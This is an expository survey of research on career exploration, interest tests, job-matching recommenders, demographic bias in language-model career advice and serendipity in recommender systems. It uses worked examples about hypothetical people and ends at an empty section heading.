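She has less reason to try illustration when she is older. Suppose she becomes a teacher, finds that the job is worth 7 a year to her, and would lose 12 by retraining as an illustrator. Trying illustration is worthwhile only if she has more than ten working years left, so it makes sense at 45 but not at 55.

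The example makes exploration look more valuable by assuming that she learns everything in one year, that a teaching job will still be there if she needs it, and that she doesn't get better at either job with practice.

### What a raise on changing jobs shows

Young people change jobs often. Topel and Ward (1992), in *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, followed American men for up to 15 years from their first jobs. A typical man worked for seven employers in his first ten years, about two thirds of the jobs he would hold in his career. Raises that came with a change of job made up at least a third of early wage growth.

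People can get a raise by changing jobs without discovering anything about their tastes, so we can't treat that third as the value of exploration. Suppose Ana, a teacher, moves to a school across town that pays 10% more for the same work, and she learns nothing about herself. Her new employer may also be paying for skills she picked up at the old school. Topel and Ward found that wages were the main influence on whether young men changed jobs, which fits looking for a better offer at least as well as it fits self-discovery.

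Raises can also understate the value of what people learn. Someone who finds out that she hates sales may happily take a pay cut to leave, and her discovery then appears as a loss in the wage data.

Job changes account for much less of college graduates' wage growth over a whole career. *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?* (Deming, 2023) used surveys that followed Americans from their teens or early twenties until their fifties, and found that 85% to 90% of graduates' wage growth came while they stayed in the same job. Graduates changed jobs often while studying and for the first two years afterwards, and then less often than people whose education ended with high school. The earlier study covered only the start of men's careers, when job changes are most common, so the two findings are compatible.

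Dividing up wage growth in this way can hide the value of a good move. Deming ranked occupations by how routine they are and found that wages hardly grew after the fourth year in a job at the 75th percentile, while in less routine work, at the 25th percentile, they were more than 20% higher after 15 years. Suppose Ana leaves a data-entry job for a teaching job with the same salary, and her pay then rises by 20% over 15 years. The whole raise counts as growth within a job, although she would have missed most of it if she had stayed in data entry.

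Graduates' wage advantage over people without degrees grows from 27% at age 25 to 60% at 55, and Deming estimates that the occupations graduates enter early on explain at least half of that growth. This may be partly because fast learners choose complex jobs, as in Deming's model. Still, the few career moves graduates make soon after college seem to matter far more than the immediate raises they bring.

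### Learning about oneself and getting better at the work

To tell self-discovery from skill, economists build models of how workers learn and compare them with the moves people make. In the model in Papageorgiou (2014), *Learning Your Comparative Advantages*, workers gradually find out on the job which occupations suit their abilities. That would explain why people change occupation less as they get older, and why some leave teaching for sales while others do the reverse. The model fitted the data better when different people were good at different things than when some were better at everything.

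In Papageorgiou's 2007 draft, doing one job also teaches a worker how well they might do others. If Ana turns out to be good at explaining anatomy in pictures, she has some reason to think she could explain it to a class. Her wages can rise with experience even if her skills don't, because she moves towards work that suits her. Unemployment slows this down. In the 2009 version, a rise in unemployment like the one in many European countries in the early 1970s reduced output per employed worker by 1% a year.

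Some jobs should also teach people more about themselves than others do. In *College Attrition and the Dynamics of Information Revelation*, Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues (2023) estimated how much, using data on 2,300 American men who had finished high school. In their model, each man starts with a rough idea of his abilities and revises it every year based on his grades or wages. He has a lot to learn, since in white-collar work a man whose hidden ability was one standard deviation above what he expected earned 36% more.

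The table shows how much of a man's uncertainty (measured as variance) about his ability in a kind of work disappears once he has done it. The one-year figures come from the study, and the four-year figures follow from them if luck in one year is independent of luck in the next.

| Kind of work | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar job after leaving college | 49% | 79% |
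| Blue-collar job after leaving college | 34% | 67% |
| White-collar job while still a student | 20% | 50% |

A student job therefore teaches much less than a year of ordinary work, and college courses teach even less. Ability in science courses had at most a 0.29 correlation with ability in either kind of job, so a man who knew exactly how good he was at science would have removed less than a tenth of his uncertainty about how productive he would be at work.

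These estimates also suggest that a year in the wrong kind of job does little lasting damage. A year of white-collar experience raises later white-collar pay by about 5.5%, and a year of blue-collar experience by about 3.5%. Someone who spends a year discovering that blue-collar work doesn't suit him loses about 2% of his later white-collar pay, plus whatever he could have earned that year. That loss is small compared with the 36%.

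But the model has only two kinds of work, and a finer measure of mismatch gives a less comforting result. In *Multidimensional Skill Mismatch*, Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues (2018) compared the mix of skills that an occupation requires with each worker's abilities for learning those skills. A poor match slowed wage growth in the current occupation and lowered wages in later ones because the worker had built up fewer skills. In the 2020 published version, they estimate that moving from the worst-matched tenth of workers to the best-matched tenth can raise each year's wages by 11% for the rest of a career, which would be $5,500 a year on a $50,000 salary.

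If this estimate is right, a bad match will keep hurting Ana after she leaves it, so she should leave soon after she learns that a job doesn't suit her. A good prediction would also be more valuable, because it could keep her out of the worst matches.

Being sure of a career may have a value of its own. Jackson's *Lifelong Gains from a Strong Start* presents a model in which workers who are more certain that they have found a good match put more into building their skills, and their wages grow faster. Jackson concludes that people without a college education are much less certain of their fit, and that this explains a substantial part of their pay gap with college graduates.

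This seems to be a good argument for shortcuts. If a reliable prediction made Ana sure at 22 instead of 27 that she wanted to teach, she could spend those five years becoming a better teacher. Early certainty may also help explain why someone like Priya, who never considered anything except pharmacy, can do well. But the certainty has to be justified, or Ana may build skills she later abandons.

### Choosing a subject in England and Scotland

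Exploration can start before the first job. English students apply for a particular subject while still at school, and most universities make them start again if they switch. Scottish students usually enter a broad faculty, take several subjects for two years, and then specialise. Malamud (2009), in *Discovering One's Talent*, used this difference to test whether degrees mainly teach skills or also help students find out what suits them.

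In Malamud's model, every course adds to a student's skills in a subject and gives her a noisy signal of how well the subject suits her. His simulations use a degree of 21 courses and two subjects. The student first takes equal numbers of courses in both, then takes the rest in the one that seems to suit her better.

| | Early choice | Late choice |
|---|---|---|
| Courses in each subject before choosing | 2 | 6 |
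| Courses in the chosen subject by graduation | 19 | 15 |
| Courses' worth of skill lost by switching | 17 | 9 |

At the noise level in the simulations, a student who has taken *n* courses in a subject should give what she learned from them a weight of *n*/(*n* + 4) and her original expectation the rest. That weight is a third after two courses and 60% after six. A student who chooses early is therefore more likely to pick the wrong subject, and she also loses more if she then works in an unrelated occupation.

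If degrees mainly teach skills, English graduates should be less likely than Scottish ones to switch to unrelated work, because they have more skills to lose. They should be more likely to switch only if students learn a lot about what suits them and a good match is valuable enough to make up for the lost skills.

About 42% of Scottish graduates took a job unrelated to their degree, and in Malamud's preferred estimate, the rate for English graduates was about 6 percentage points higher. The main analysis covered people who graduated in 1980 and sorted subjects and jobs into 12 broad fields, so a physics graduate who became a programmer counted as having switched fields.

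Undecided English students might pick a Scottish university so that they can choose a subject later, which would distort the comparison. Malamud therefore based the estimate on where students had lived before university. Two other checks support the result. Welsh students choose as early as English ones, and their rate of switching was not significantly different. Switching rates also did not differ significantly between people with English and Scottish graduate degrees, which both require an early choice. The Scots were not simply reluctant to change their minds, since 18% of them changed subject during university, compared with 7% of the English.

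The gap shrinks after adjusting for where graduates worked, and in a separate survey it is no longer statistically significant. Malamud warns against relying on that adjustment, because people who switch fields may also choose different places to live.

*Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) found no difference in average pay between the two countries, either in graduates' first year of work or six years later. Graduates' satisfaction with what their degrees had done for them also did not differ. Those who switched fields earned about 7% less in their first year than those who didn't, but the gap had closed six years later.

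So the extra time to explore led more Scots into work related to their degrees without detectably raising their pay. Malamud suggests that the benefit may have been enjoyment that wages don't measure, or that the Scots' better matches may have roughly offset the English graduates' greater skills. English graduates may also have corrected their mistakes by switching. If so, a poor choice of subject at 17 is often recoverable, which should reassure an adviser.

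American students can mostly choose when to specialise. In *The Major Decision*, a preliminary study of graduates in science, engineering and business, Bridet and Leighton (2015) simulated requiring students to choose a field on entering college. The share who ended up working in the field that suited them best fell from 77% to 70%, and expected lifetime earnings fell by 1.5%.

In Bridet and Leighton's simulation, forcing an early choice also reduced switching, from 24% to 20%, whereas Malamud found more switching where students chose early. Bridet and Leighton estimate that changing fields costs a worker about a year and a half of wages, so in their model more people stay in a field that doesn't suit them. A low switching rate can therefore mean that people chose well or that they are stuck, and a career service shouldn't measure its success by that rate alone.

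They also found that American students who specialised late were more likely to change fields afterwards. In their model, students put off the choice when their courses have left them unsure which field suits them. The switching therefore isn't necessarily evidence against exploring, since choosing earlier wouldn't have made these students any surer.

### If students knew their abilities from the start

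Arcidiacono and colleagues used their model to simulate what would happen if all school leavers knew how good they would be at each kind of study and work, as if a perfect adviser had told them. The share of men who graduated from a four-year college rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the share who left college and never returned fell from 32.4% to 26.1%.

Who went to college changed more than the graduation rate, which rose only slightly. Some men who would have enrolled and dropped out didn't enrol, and the share who never attended rose by more than 5 points. Others, many of them from poorer families, had expected college to suit them badly, learned that they were wrong, and graduated. Graduation rose by over 6 points among men from families with below-average incomes, and by less than half as much among the rest.

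Men also sorted into work much more sharply by ability. At age 28, science graduates in white-collar jobs had earned about 46% more than blue-collar workers without degrees. With full information, they earned about 90% more, mainly because men with high white-collar ability now chose science degrees. The wider gap reflects a change in who does which work, so it doesn't mean that everybody gained. The share working full time also rose, from under 68% to over 76%.

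The simulation gives these men complete information about their abilities, so it sets an upper limit on how much an adviser could improve their prospects, as the model scores them, by telling them about those abilities. But an adviser could raise graduation by more than the simulation's 4.4 points by persuading men who would be better off elsewhere to go to college. A company that advertised its assistant's effect on graduation rates might therefore be advertising the results of bad advice.

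The estimated gain also depends heavily on the model. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimated in their 2016 version that full information would raise the graduation rate by 9 percentage points, about twice as much.

An adviser who could predict tastes might provide a benefit that this simulation leaves out. The men learned their abilities, but their preferences still changed unpredictably. A man could know exactly what he would earn as an engineer and still have to find out whether he liked the work.

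### People who can't afford a bad year

Ana's bad year as an illustrator was worth 1 to her. If that means she can't pay the rent, she will have to teach first, even though that lowers her expected total. If she saves for five years and then tries illustration, her expected total is 307.5, which is 10 less than if she had started with it. If she can never afford the trial, her total stays at 240.

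People with little money may face this problem as soon as they graduate. Scott-Clayton, Minaya and colleagues (2025) studied the first jobs of graduates from a large urban public college system, who had to balance immediate needs against the later benefits of a good start. Libassi, a coauthor, reports in a summary of the research that graduates from lower-income families had starting salaries of $38,000, compared with $43,000 for the others. Their employers also paid less on average ($53,000, compared with $64,000), so these graduates may have had less room to move up.

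These figures measure a gap but not its cause. Some graduates may have taken the first offer because they couldn't afford to wait, while others may have lacked contacts or not known what else was available. An assistant can fairly easily supply missing information. If the problem is rent, a prediction is more useful to Ana than to a richer classmate, because she can't risk trying illustration to find out whether she likes it, but she still doesn't get to try it. A paid placement would let her try it and keep her flat, so an assistant that knows she is short of money should look for one before advising her to give up the idea.

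## Using interest tests and algorithms in career guidance

Ana could lose her flat if she spent a year trying illustration, whereas an interest test takes a few minutes. The US Department of Labor's careers site, which hosts one such test, gets over a million visits a month. Even a weak test is worth taking, but these tests are better at predicting how well people will do in a job than how much they will like it.

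### From answers to occupations

The best-known interest tests use six types of interest that the psychologist John Holland described. The examples below mostly follow *A preliminary analysis of the psychometric properties*, a study of a German version of the Department of Labor's test.

| Type | What the person likes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic (R) | Working with hands, tools and machines | Woodworking, mechanics |
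| Investigative (I) | Thinking through complex problems | Scientific research |
| Artistic (A) | Open-ended, creative work | Painting, dancing |
| Social (S) | Helping, teaching and caring | Nursing, primary teaching |
| Enterprising (E) | Persuading and leading | Selling, managing |
| Conventional (C) | Orderly, systematic work | Accounting, tracking shipments |

Ana rates a list of activities, and the test averages her ratings for each type. Every occupation also has a score for each type, based either on expert ratings or on the average interests of people who already do the job. The test then lists the occupations whose scores best match hers. Older methods compare only the one to three strongest types, while Ertl, Hartmann and Wunderlich (2022) use all six in *Impact of Interest Congruence on Study Outcomes*.

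They do this by turning each set of scores into a point on a map. Holland arranged the types around a hexagon in the order of the table, so that neighbours are similar and Social is opposite Realistic. If the corners are one unit from the centre, a person's position is

*x* = R − S + ½(I − A − E + C)

*y* = 0.87 × (I + A − E − C)

and a shorter distance between two points means a better fit. All the scores in this example are invented.

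| | R | I | A | S | E | C | Distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | |
| Children's nurse | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Teacher | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Medical illustrator | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Accountant | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9.2 |

Accountancy is clearly a poor match for Ana, but the other three occupations are almost tied. If her Artistic score were 5 instead of 4, teaching would come first. She should therefore give more weight to accountancy's last place than to which occupation came first.

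The map also loses information. Carpentry and caring for people are opposite interests that cancel out, so someone who loves both lands in the centre, next to someone who is not interested in anything. The hexagon describes Americans' interests well but may not fit people elsewhere. *Iconographic Professional Interests Inventory (3IP)* reports that most quantitative studies in other countries have failed to confirm it.

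### What a good fit predicts

Predictive validity is how strongly a test score correlates with a later outcome. In *Vocational Interests and Performance*, Nye, Su and colleagues combined 60 studies of whether interests predict performance and persistence. *Interest congruence and performance* (2017) repeated the analysis for performance with 92 studies. In *Are you interested?* (2011), Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues looked mainly at single interest scores, such as how Social a person is, rather than the match between a person and a job. Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction* describes research on job satisfaction by Kevin Hoff and colleagues.

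The third column of the table converts each correlation, *r*, into the chance that, of two workers picked at random, the one with the better fit (or the higher interest score) also has the better outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, this chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

| Predictor and outcome | Correlation | How often the higher scorer does better | Evidence |
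|---|---|---|---|
| Fit and persistence at work | 0.36 | 62% | 60 studies, about 568 correlations in all |
| Fit and performance at work | 0.30 | 60% | The same 60 studies |
| Fit and job performance, 2017 analysis | 0.32 | 60% | 92 studies, 1,858 correlations |
| Single interest score and job performance | 0.14 | 54% | 74 studies, 141 samples |
| Fit and job satisfaction | 0.19 | 56% | 105 studies, 39,602 people |

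The estimates for performance disagree less than they seem to. A high Social score helps only in a social job, so a single interest score should predict performance less well than the fit between a person's interests and the job. The 2017 analysis found this, with correlations of 0.32 for fit and 0.16 for interest scores alone. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also got a higher figure, 0.23, for scales designed for a particular job.

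Satisfaction is closest to what Ana wants to know, and it is what a careers site advertises when it promises "work you'll love", but it is the outcome that interest fit predicts least well. Hoff thinks this is because satisfaction also depends on the employer, the boss, colleagues and pay. He thinks interest tests are more useful for guiding people towards jobs where they will perform better and earn more.

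The correlation of 0.19 may understate how much a test could help someone who hasn't chosen a career yet. Few people who hate numbers become accountants, so studies of workers contain few of the bad matches that a test could most easily prevent. *Misfit matters* adds that earlier studies rarely separated jobs that offer too much of something from jobs that offer too little. Ana, for example, might mind a job with no drawing far more than one with a bit too much of it.

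Fellow students may matter as well. Ertl and colleagues followed 10,226 German first-year students for eight years. Whether students finished their degree depended more on how closely their interests matched their fellow students' than on how well those interests fitted the occupation they were aiming for. Fit with the occupation mattered more for grades. In most cases, neither was more than marginally linked to satisfaction.

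### Testing a 16-year-old

A test is more useful if the interests it measures will last. *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents' vocational interests* (De Fruyt, Crispim and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of 66 studies that tested the same people more than once. The correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.55 to 0.58 at ages 12 to 18, about 0.70 at 18 to 24, and about 0.80 at 25 to 30. By the same conversion into odds, if Ana is more Artistic than a classmate now, there is about a 69% chance that she will still be more Artistic at a later test. For two people in their late twenties, the chance would be about 80%.

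Interests are stable enough for the test to be useful, but they change enough that Ana should take it again before she commits to anything. Stable interests also don't prove that people have found what suits them. Someone's interests may stay the same because she has stopped trying new things, as can happen in foreclosure.

Interests also differ between the sexes. De Fruyt and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of about half a million people, in which men scored 0.84 standard deviations higher than women on Realistic interests, so the average man outscored about 80% of women. Women scored 0.68 higher on Social interests. In their own survey of 234,857 Brazilian pupils, De Fruyt and colleagues found that the gap in Realistic interests was 0.21 at about age 11, 0.60 at about 14 and 0.88 at about 17. Each age group contained different pupils, but the pattern suggests the gap grows during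 the years when pupils choose subjects.

A test that measures these interests accurately will suggest engineering to many more boys than girls. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from biology and how much from upbringing, and a test can't settle that. But when a girl who has never held a spanner says she wouldn't enjoy repairing an engine, she is guessing about an experience feature. The same goes for a boy who has never looked after a child, or a pupil whose family couldn't afford music lessons. A designer could add the answer "I've never tried this" and have the test suggest some of those activities instead of counting them as dislikes.

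### Software that learns from clicks and hires

Job-matching software can use what people do as well as what they say they like. *Designing labor market recommender systems* describes a French system that used job seekers' histories, the text of vacancies and firms' past hiring. In 57% of cases, the job a person later got was among the system's first 100 recommendations.

That is an impressive prediction, but the job a person gets isn't necessarily the best one to show her. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, explain why with a model of job search. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so a long shot has to be a better job to be worth an application. Call the amount by which a job clears that bar its surplus, Δ. If *p* is the chance that an application succeeds, then showing someone the vacancy is worth

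*p* × ln(1 + e^Δ)

The formula measures Δ in units of how unpredictable her taste is. Here are three invented vacancies for Ana:

| Vacancy | Chance of success | Surplus | Chance that she applies | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio she would love | 10% | 2 | 88% | 0.21 |
| Publisher she would like | 30% | 0.5 | 62% | 0.29 |
| Warehouse that needs staff | 50% | −2 | 12% | 0.06 |

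Software would put the studio first if it predicted which vacancies she would apply for, and the warehouse first if it ranked them by her chance of success. The publisher's vacancy is the most valuable one to show her.

In two field experiments with the French public employment service, job seekers responded better to rankings that combined both considerations. An approximation of the ideal ranking did best on the team's measure of welfare, but a ranking based on predicted applications came close. Software that predicts what people apply for may therefore serve them fairly well. But the model assumes that people can tell from an advertisement how much they would like a job, so it is of little use to someone still finding out what she likes.

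### What happened when job seekers got suggestions

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing advice to jobseekers at low cost*, invited job seekers to search for real jobs in twelve weekly sessions. Half of them were also shown vacancies in related occupations. They considered a wider range of jobs and got over 40% more interviews than the other half. The gains were largest for people who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for a few months.

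*Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022) reports a later study by the same team of 800 people in north-west England who had been unemployed for over five years on average. When someone searched for an occupation, the site added up to ten others that workers in that occupation often move to or that need similar skills. People who got these suggestions included nearly four times as many occupations in such searches as those who didn't. Their chances of finding a job that lasted at least six months, and of reaching a set level of earnings, rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. This was a relative improvement of 20% to 40%, but it was significant only at the 10% level. Each extra user cost essentially nothing, so even a smaller effect would justify the suggestions.

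Good suggestions can stop working when too many people follow them. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with about 92,000 unemployed people in Denmark, in which the share who got advice differed between regions. The advice showed people occupations that similar workers had recently moved into, the number of vacancies in occupations they had already chosen, or both. Where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, those who did worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more over the following year. The gain disappeared where more than three quarters got it, because people with similar profiles received similar advice and competed for the same jobs.

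Showing people the vacancy counts made them concentrate on the occupations they had already chosen, but it raised their earnings about as much as suggesting new occupations did. A narrower search can therefore help someone who knows what she wants and only needs information about where the jobs are.

An experiment in Sweden found much less crowding. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) describes a trial, with 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies, that added recommendations to the country's largest job board. The software used collaborative filtering, the method from the restaurant example, with clicks in place of ratings. People who saw the recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often, but their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. Their employment rate rose by about 0.7%, or 0.6% in a later summary of the study.

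Recommending a job raised a person's chance of being employed there by about 2%. The extra applications alone would have raised it by 3.1%, but people were less likely to get the additional jobs they applied for, which reduced the gain by about one percentage point. Competition from other users reduced it by only about 0.05 percentage points. The results may differ from Denmark's because of what each system recommended. The Danish system could suggest the same occupation to thousands of people, while the Swedish lists named particular vacancies and differed from person to person. Recommendations further from a person's usual occupation or area had larger effects.

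Another way to avoid crowding is to show people where the competition is. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports experiments in which telling people which vacancies had few or no applicants increased applications to those vacancies by 0.9% to 6.4%.

Some job seekers lack information about their own skills more than about vacancies. Kiss, Garlick and colleagues (2023) tested young people's skills in South Africa, including communication and numeracy, for *Jobseekers' Beliefs about Comparative Advantage and (Mis)Directed Search*. Many thought they were better at the skill in which they had scored lower relative to other people, and they applied for jobs accordingly. After learning their results, they searched no harder, but they turned to jobs that suited their skills, and their earnings and job quality rose. This is good evidence that people can learn from a test what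 they might otherwise have learned more slowly from a string of failed applications.

All these trials measured mainly interviews, employment and pay. They don't show whether people liked the new occupations any better than the old ones.

### Language models as career advisers

A language model can respond to the details Ana gives it, including details that should make no difference. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked models for help with job negotiations 86,000 times. In most requests, the candidates were identical except for their first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The difference was $1,594 with Llama 3.3 and $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to share options and relocation help for men, although nobody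 had mentioned children or said what they wanted.

Guessing from averages, as a recommender does with a new user, might justify putting remote work higher on a woman's list, if women do want it more often, but it can't justify the lower salaries, since there is no reason to think a woman wants less money for the same job. Ana can't notice the difference if she sees only the answer meant for her.

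Family income can matter even more. For *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models act as school counsellors and collected 243,000 multiple-choice answers. When the models had almost no other information about a student, they rated a low-income student's prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale than those of a student with no specified background, and an affluent student's 0.39 points higher. Teachers also tend to expect less of poorer pupils, but some of the models' biases were the opposite of human ones. For example, the models rated African American girls' college prospects above those of the student with no specified background.

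The average bias across all groups fell from 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. Ana should therefore give an assistant her marks and examples of what she has enjoyed. If money is tight, she needs to tell the assistant so that it can look for paid placements, but it may then suggest less ambitious careers. She could ask for career ideas first and mention money when she asks how to try them.

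Older models showed similar patterns. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), the universities one model recommended for poorer profiles had a reputation score 41% lower than those it recommended for rich ones. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) gives examples of models suggesting more senior, technical and better-paid jobs to men than to women.

Removing the differences between groups doesn't guarantee good advice, because a model can give everyone the same stereotype. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) compared career essays that a model wrote under a gender-biased instruction and under a neutral one. The suggested occupations matched the stereotype for the person's sex 74% of the time under the biased instruction and 35% under the neutral one. But under the neutral instruction, the model gave everybody the same stereotypically male default, which a designer who checked only for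 equal treatment of boys and girls would have missed.

Researchers have studied whether models give too many people the same career ideas less than whether they treat groups differently. The Danish experiment suggests that suggesting the same jobs to many people would be a problem even if the ideas were good, since a popular chatbot could send far more people after those jobs than any regional programme could.

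A tool that draws on real people's experiences can offer more variety. *Same Stories, Different Journeys* (2026) tested JobMate, which applies surrogation to careers through a set of chatbots that each present a career story from a peer's social media posts. Participants discovered options such as user research for psychology graduates, and one reconsidered a path they had dismissed. But JobMate could suggest only paths in its collection, and participants noticed that public-sector careers were scarce.

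### Turning a prediction into things to try

Weak predictions are much more useful as a list of jobs to try than as a single recommendation. Suppose that a job picked at random has a 30% chance of suiting Ana, and that a job near the top of her interest test results has a 40% chance. If she tries the top three instead of just taking the first, the chance that at least one suits her rises from 40% to 78% (1 − 0.6³). Trying three jobs picked at random would give her a 66% chance, so the test helps, but less than trying several jobs does.

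The calculation assumes that disliking one job doesn't change her chances of liking the others. If all three are kinds of nursing, she may dislike them for the same reason, so she should pick suggestions that differ from each other. She should also add one low-ranked job that she is curious about, in case the test was wrong about it.

After spending an afternoon in each job, Ana should note separately what she thought of the tasks and the people. An interest test predicts only how she might feel about the tasks, and an unpleasant supervisor could put her off a job that suits her. When she takes the test again, she can answer some of the questions from experience.

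Users and designers should watch for signs that a tool is narrowing people's choices:

- Ana changes only the name, sex or family income in her request and gets different careers.
- People with quite different interests get the same few suggestions. A designer can count how many distinct occupations the tool suggests to every thousand users.
- Her suggestions become more alike each month, although she hasn't tried any of them.
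- The tool never mentions whole areas of work, such as the public sector, and doesn't warn her that they are missing from its data.
- Undecided users consider fewer occupations after they start using it. For people who have already explored and decided, the same change may only mean that the tool is helping them find a job.

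## Designing recommendations that surprise people

Ana might waste an afternoon if she tries a job that ranks low on her interest test. A music app can take a similar risk with Ruth every day, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. Suppose Ruth mostly listens to English folk songs, the app plays her a Romanian wedding tune, and she loves it. Recommendation researchers call it serendipity when a user likes an item they did not expect.

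### What counts as serendipity

Most definitions of serendipity require an item to be relevant, novel and unexpected. In *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of novelty and four kinds of unexpectedness. A film can be novel because the user first heard of it from the recommender, or because the recommendation led her to watch it. It can be unexpected because she didn't expect to enjoy it, didn't expect the site to suggest it, wouldn't have found it herself, or usually watches something different. Combining these gives eight definitions of serendipity, and a film can meet one without meeting the others.

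*What Is Serendipity?* (2025), an interview study, concludes that users find an unplanned encounter serendipitous only if it feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. That is a higher standard than getting a click. A funny clip that a user forgets by lunchtime might feel lucky and fresh, but it hasn't enriched them.

### Scoring three songs

An app has to estimate serendipity before Ruth hears the song. A common formula is

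serendipity = surprise × relevance

A song's surprise to a listener can be measured as its average distance from the songs she has already played. One way to calculate the distance between two songs is to divide the number of labels they share by the number of different labels they have between them, then subtract the result from 1.

Suppose Ruth has played two songs, labelled "folk, guitar, English" and "folk, violin, English". The table shows scores for three new songs, using invented predictions of relevance.

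| Song | Labels | Distance from first | Distance from second | Surprise | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New folk ballad | folk, guitar, English | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Wedding tune | folk, violin, Romanian | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.455 |
| Metal track | metal, drums, Norwegian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

The wedding tune is the best choice because it is fairly surprising and she will probably like it. The app should be least confident about the metal track, since it has no evidence of how she responds to anything similar.

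Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics*, checked such formulas against the answers of 11,429 users of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Each user saw one recommended product and rated whether it was "a pleasant surprise". Measures of surprise alone did not predict those ratings, and all but one had a slightly negative correlation with them. Multiplying the average distance used in the table by relevance raised the correlation to 0.60, and also multiplying by how timely the user found the recommendation raised it to 0.72.

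Those figures overstate how well an app could do, because the relevance and timeliness scores were the user's own answers in the same survey, and an app would have to predict them.

The choice of distance also matters. Using the distance from the most similar item in the user's history, instead of the average distance, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.01. The users had clicked on about 1,500 products each, so nearly anything the app recommended probably resembled at least one of them.

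### Whether people like being surprised

Kotkov and colleagues asked 475 MovieLens members about 2,146 films they had rated at least 3.5 stars out of 5. Under seven of the eight definitions of serendipity, members were more likely to say a film had broadened their preferences if it was serendipitous. But whether a film was serendipitous made no significant difference, under any of the definitions, to whether they were glad they had watched it.

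Members were less glad to have watched films that they hadn't expected to enjoy. But films of a type they wouldn't have found by themselves did the most to broaden their preferences, with about eight times the odds of a higher rating for doing so. So a designer should look for things that users wouldn't come across by themselves, rather than things they expect to dislike.

The survey left out films that people had rated poorly, so it can't show how many disappointing films a member would have to sit through for each good surprise.

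Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, compared four algorithms, randomly assigned to users, using 2,348 earlier responses from the same Taobao survey. One recommended whatever product had the most clicks overall. Users found its recommendations the most unexpected and the least satisfying. They were most satisfied with an algorithm that used the order of people's clicks to link products from different categories. This algorithm's lead over the other two personalised algorithms was significant only among the more curious half of users.

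The Taobao study found that serendipity was associated with satisfaction and the MovieLens study didn't, but they made different comparisons. MovieLens members compared surprising films they liked with other films they liked, so satisfaction could differ less between the two groups of films. Taobao shoppers judged a product from its picture, price and short description, and a "pleasant surprise" is pleasant by definition. The MovieLens answers seem more useful for preference discovery because members had watched the films.

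### Why recommendations narrow

A recommender that learns from past clicks can get stuck in a loop, which Su, Wang and colleagues describe in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023). People can respond only to what the system shows them. The system trains on their responses, becomes more confident about the things they have already chosen, and shows them more of the same. If it has underestimated how much Ruth likes jazz and hardly ever plays her any, it will collect too little evidence to correct the mistake.

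The best-known test of how personalisation affects variety comes from Spotify. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues) reports an experiment with 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home page offered each of them ten podcasts. About half saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, sex and country. The rest saw podcasts that software chose mainly based on the music they listened to.

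People with personalised suggestions played 28.9% more podcasts on average. The whole increase came from people who wouldn't otherwise have played any. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy:

−Σ *s* ln *s*

Here *s* is the share of a person's listening in each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, an even split between two categories scores 0.69, and an even split between four scores 1.39. Among people who would have played podcasts under either system, personalisation reduced this score by about 11%. Listeners also became about 6% more different from each other.

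In an experiment on Spotify, personalised recommendations got more people to try podcasts there for the first time, but made each listener's choices narrower. The comparison group also got recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether either group listened more narrowly than it would have by browsing alone.

Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalisation also narrowed what individuals consumed, and another by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or increased it. They explain how a person's variety can rise while the variety across people falls. If four people each play a different item, and a recommender then gets them all to play the same two, each person has more variety but the group has less.

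*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of Netflix, estimates that replacing its recommender with a popularity-based one would reduce engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse. That would fit the Spotify result if the lost diversity were mainly differences between viewers. A recommender's effect on diversity also seems to depend on who is watching. *PersonaAct* (2026), which used simulated users to test how varied the feeds on three Chinese video platforms are, found that how easily a user can escape a narrow feed depends on both the platform's design and the user's habits.

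### Widening the list

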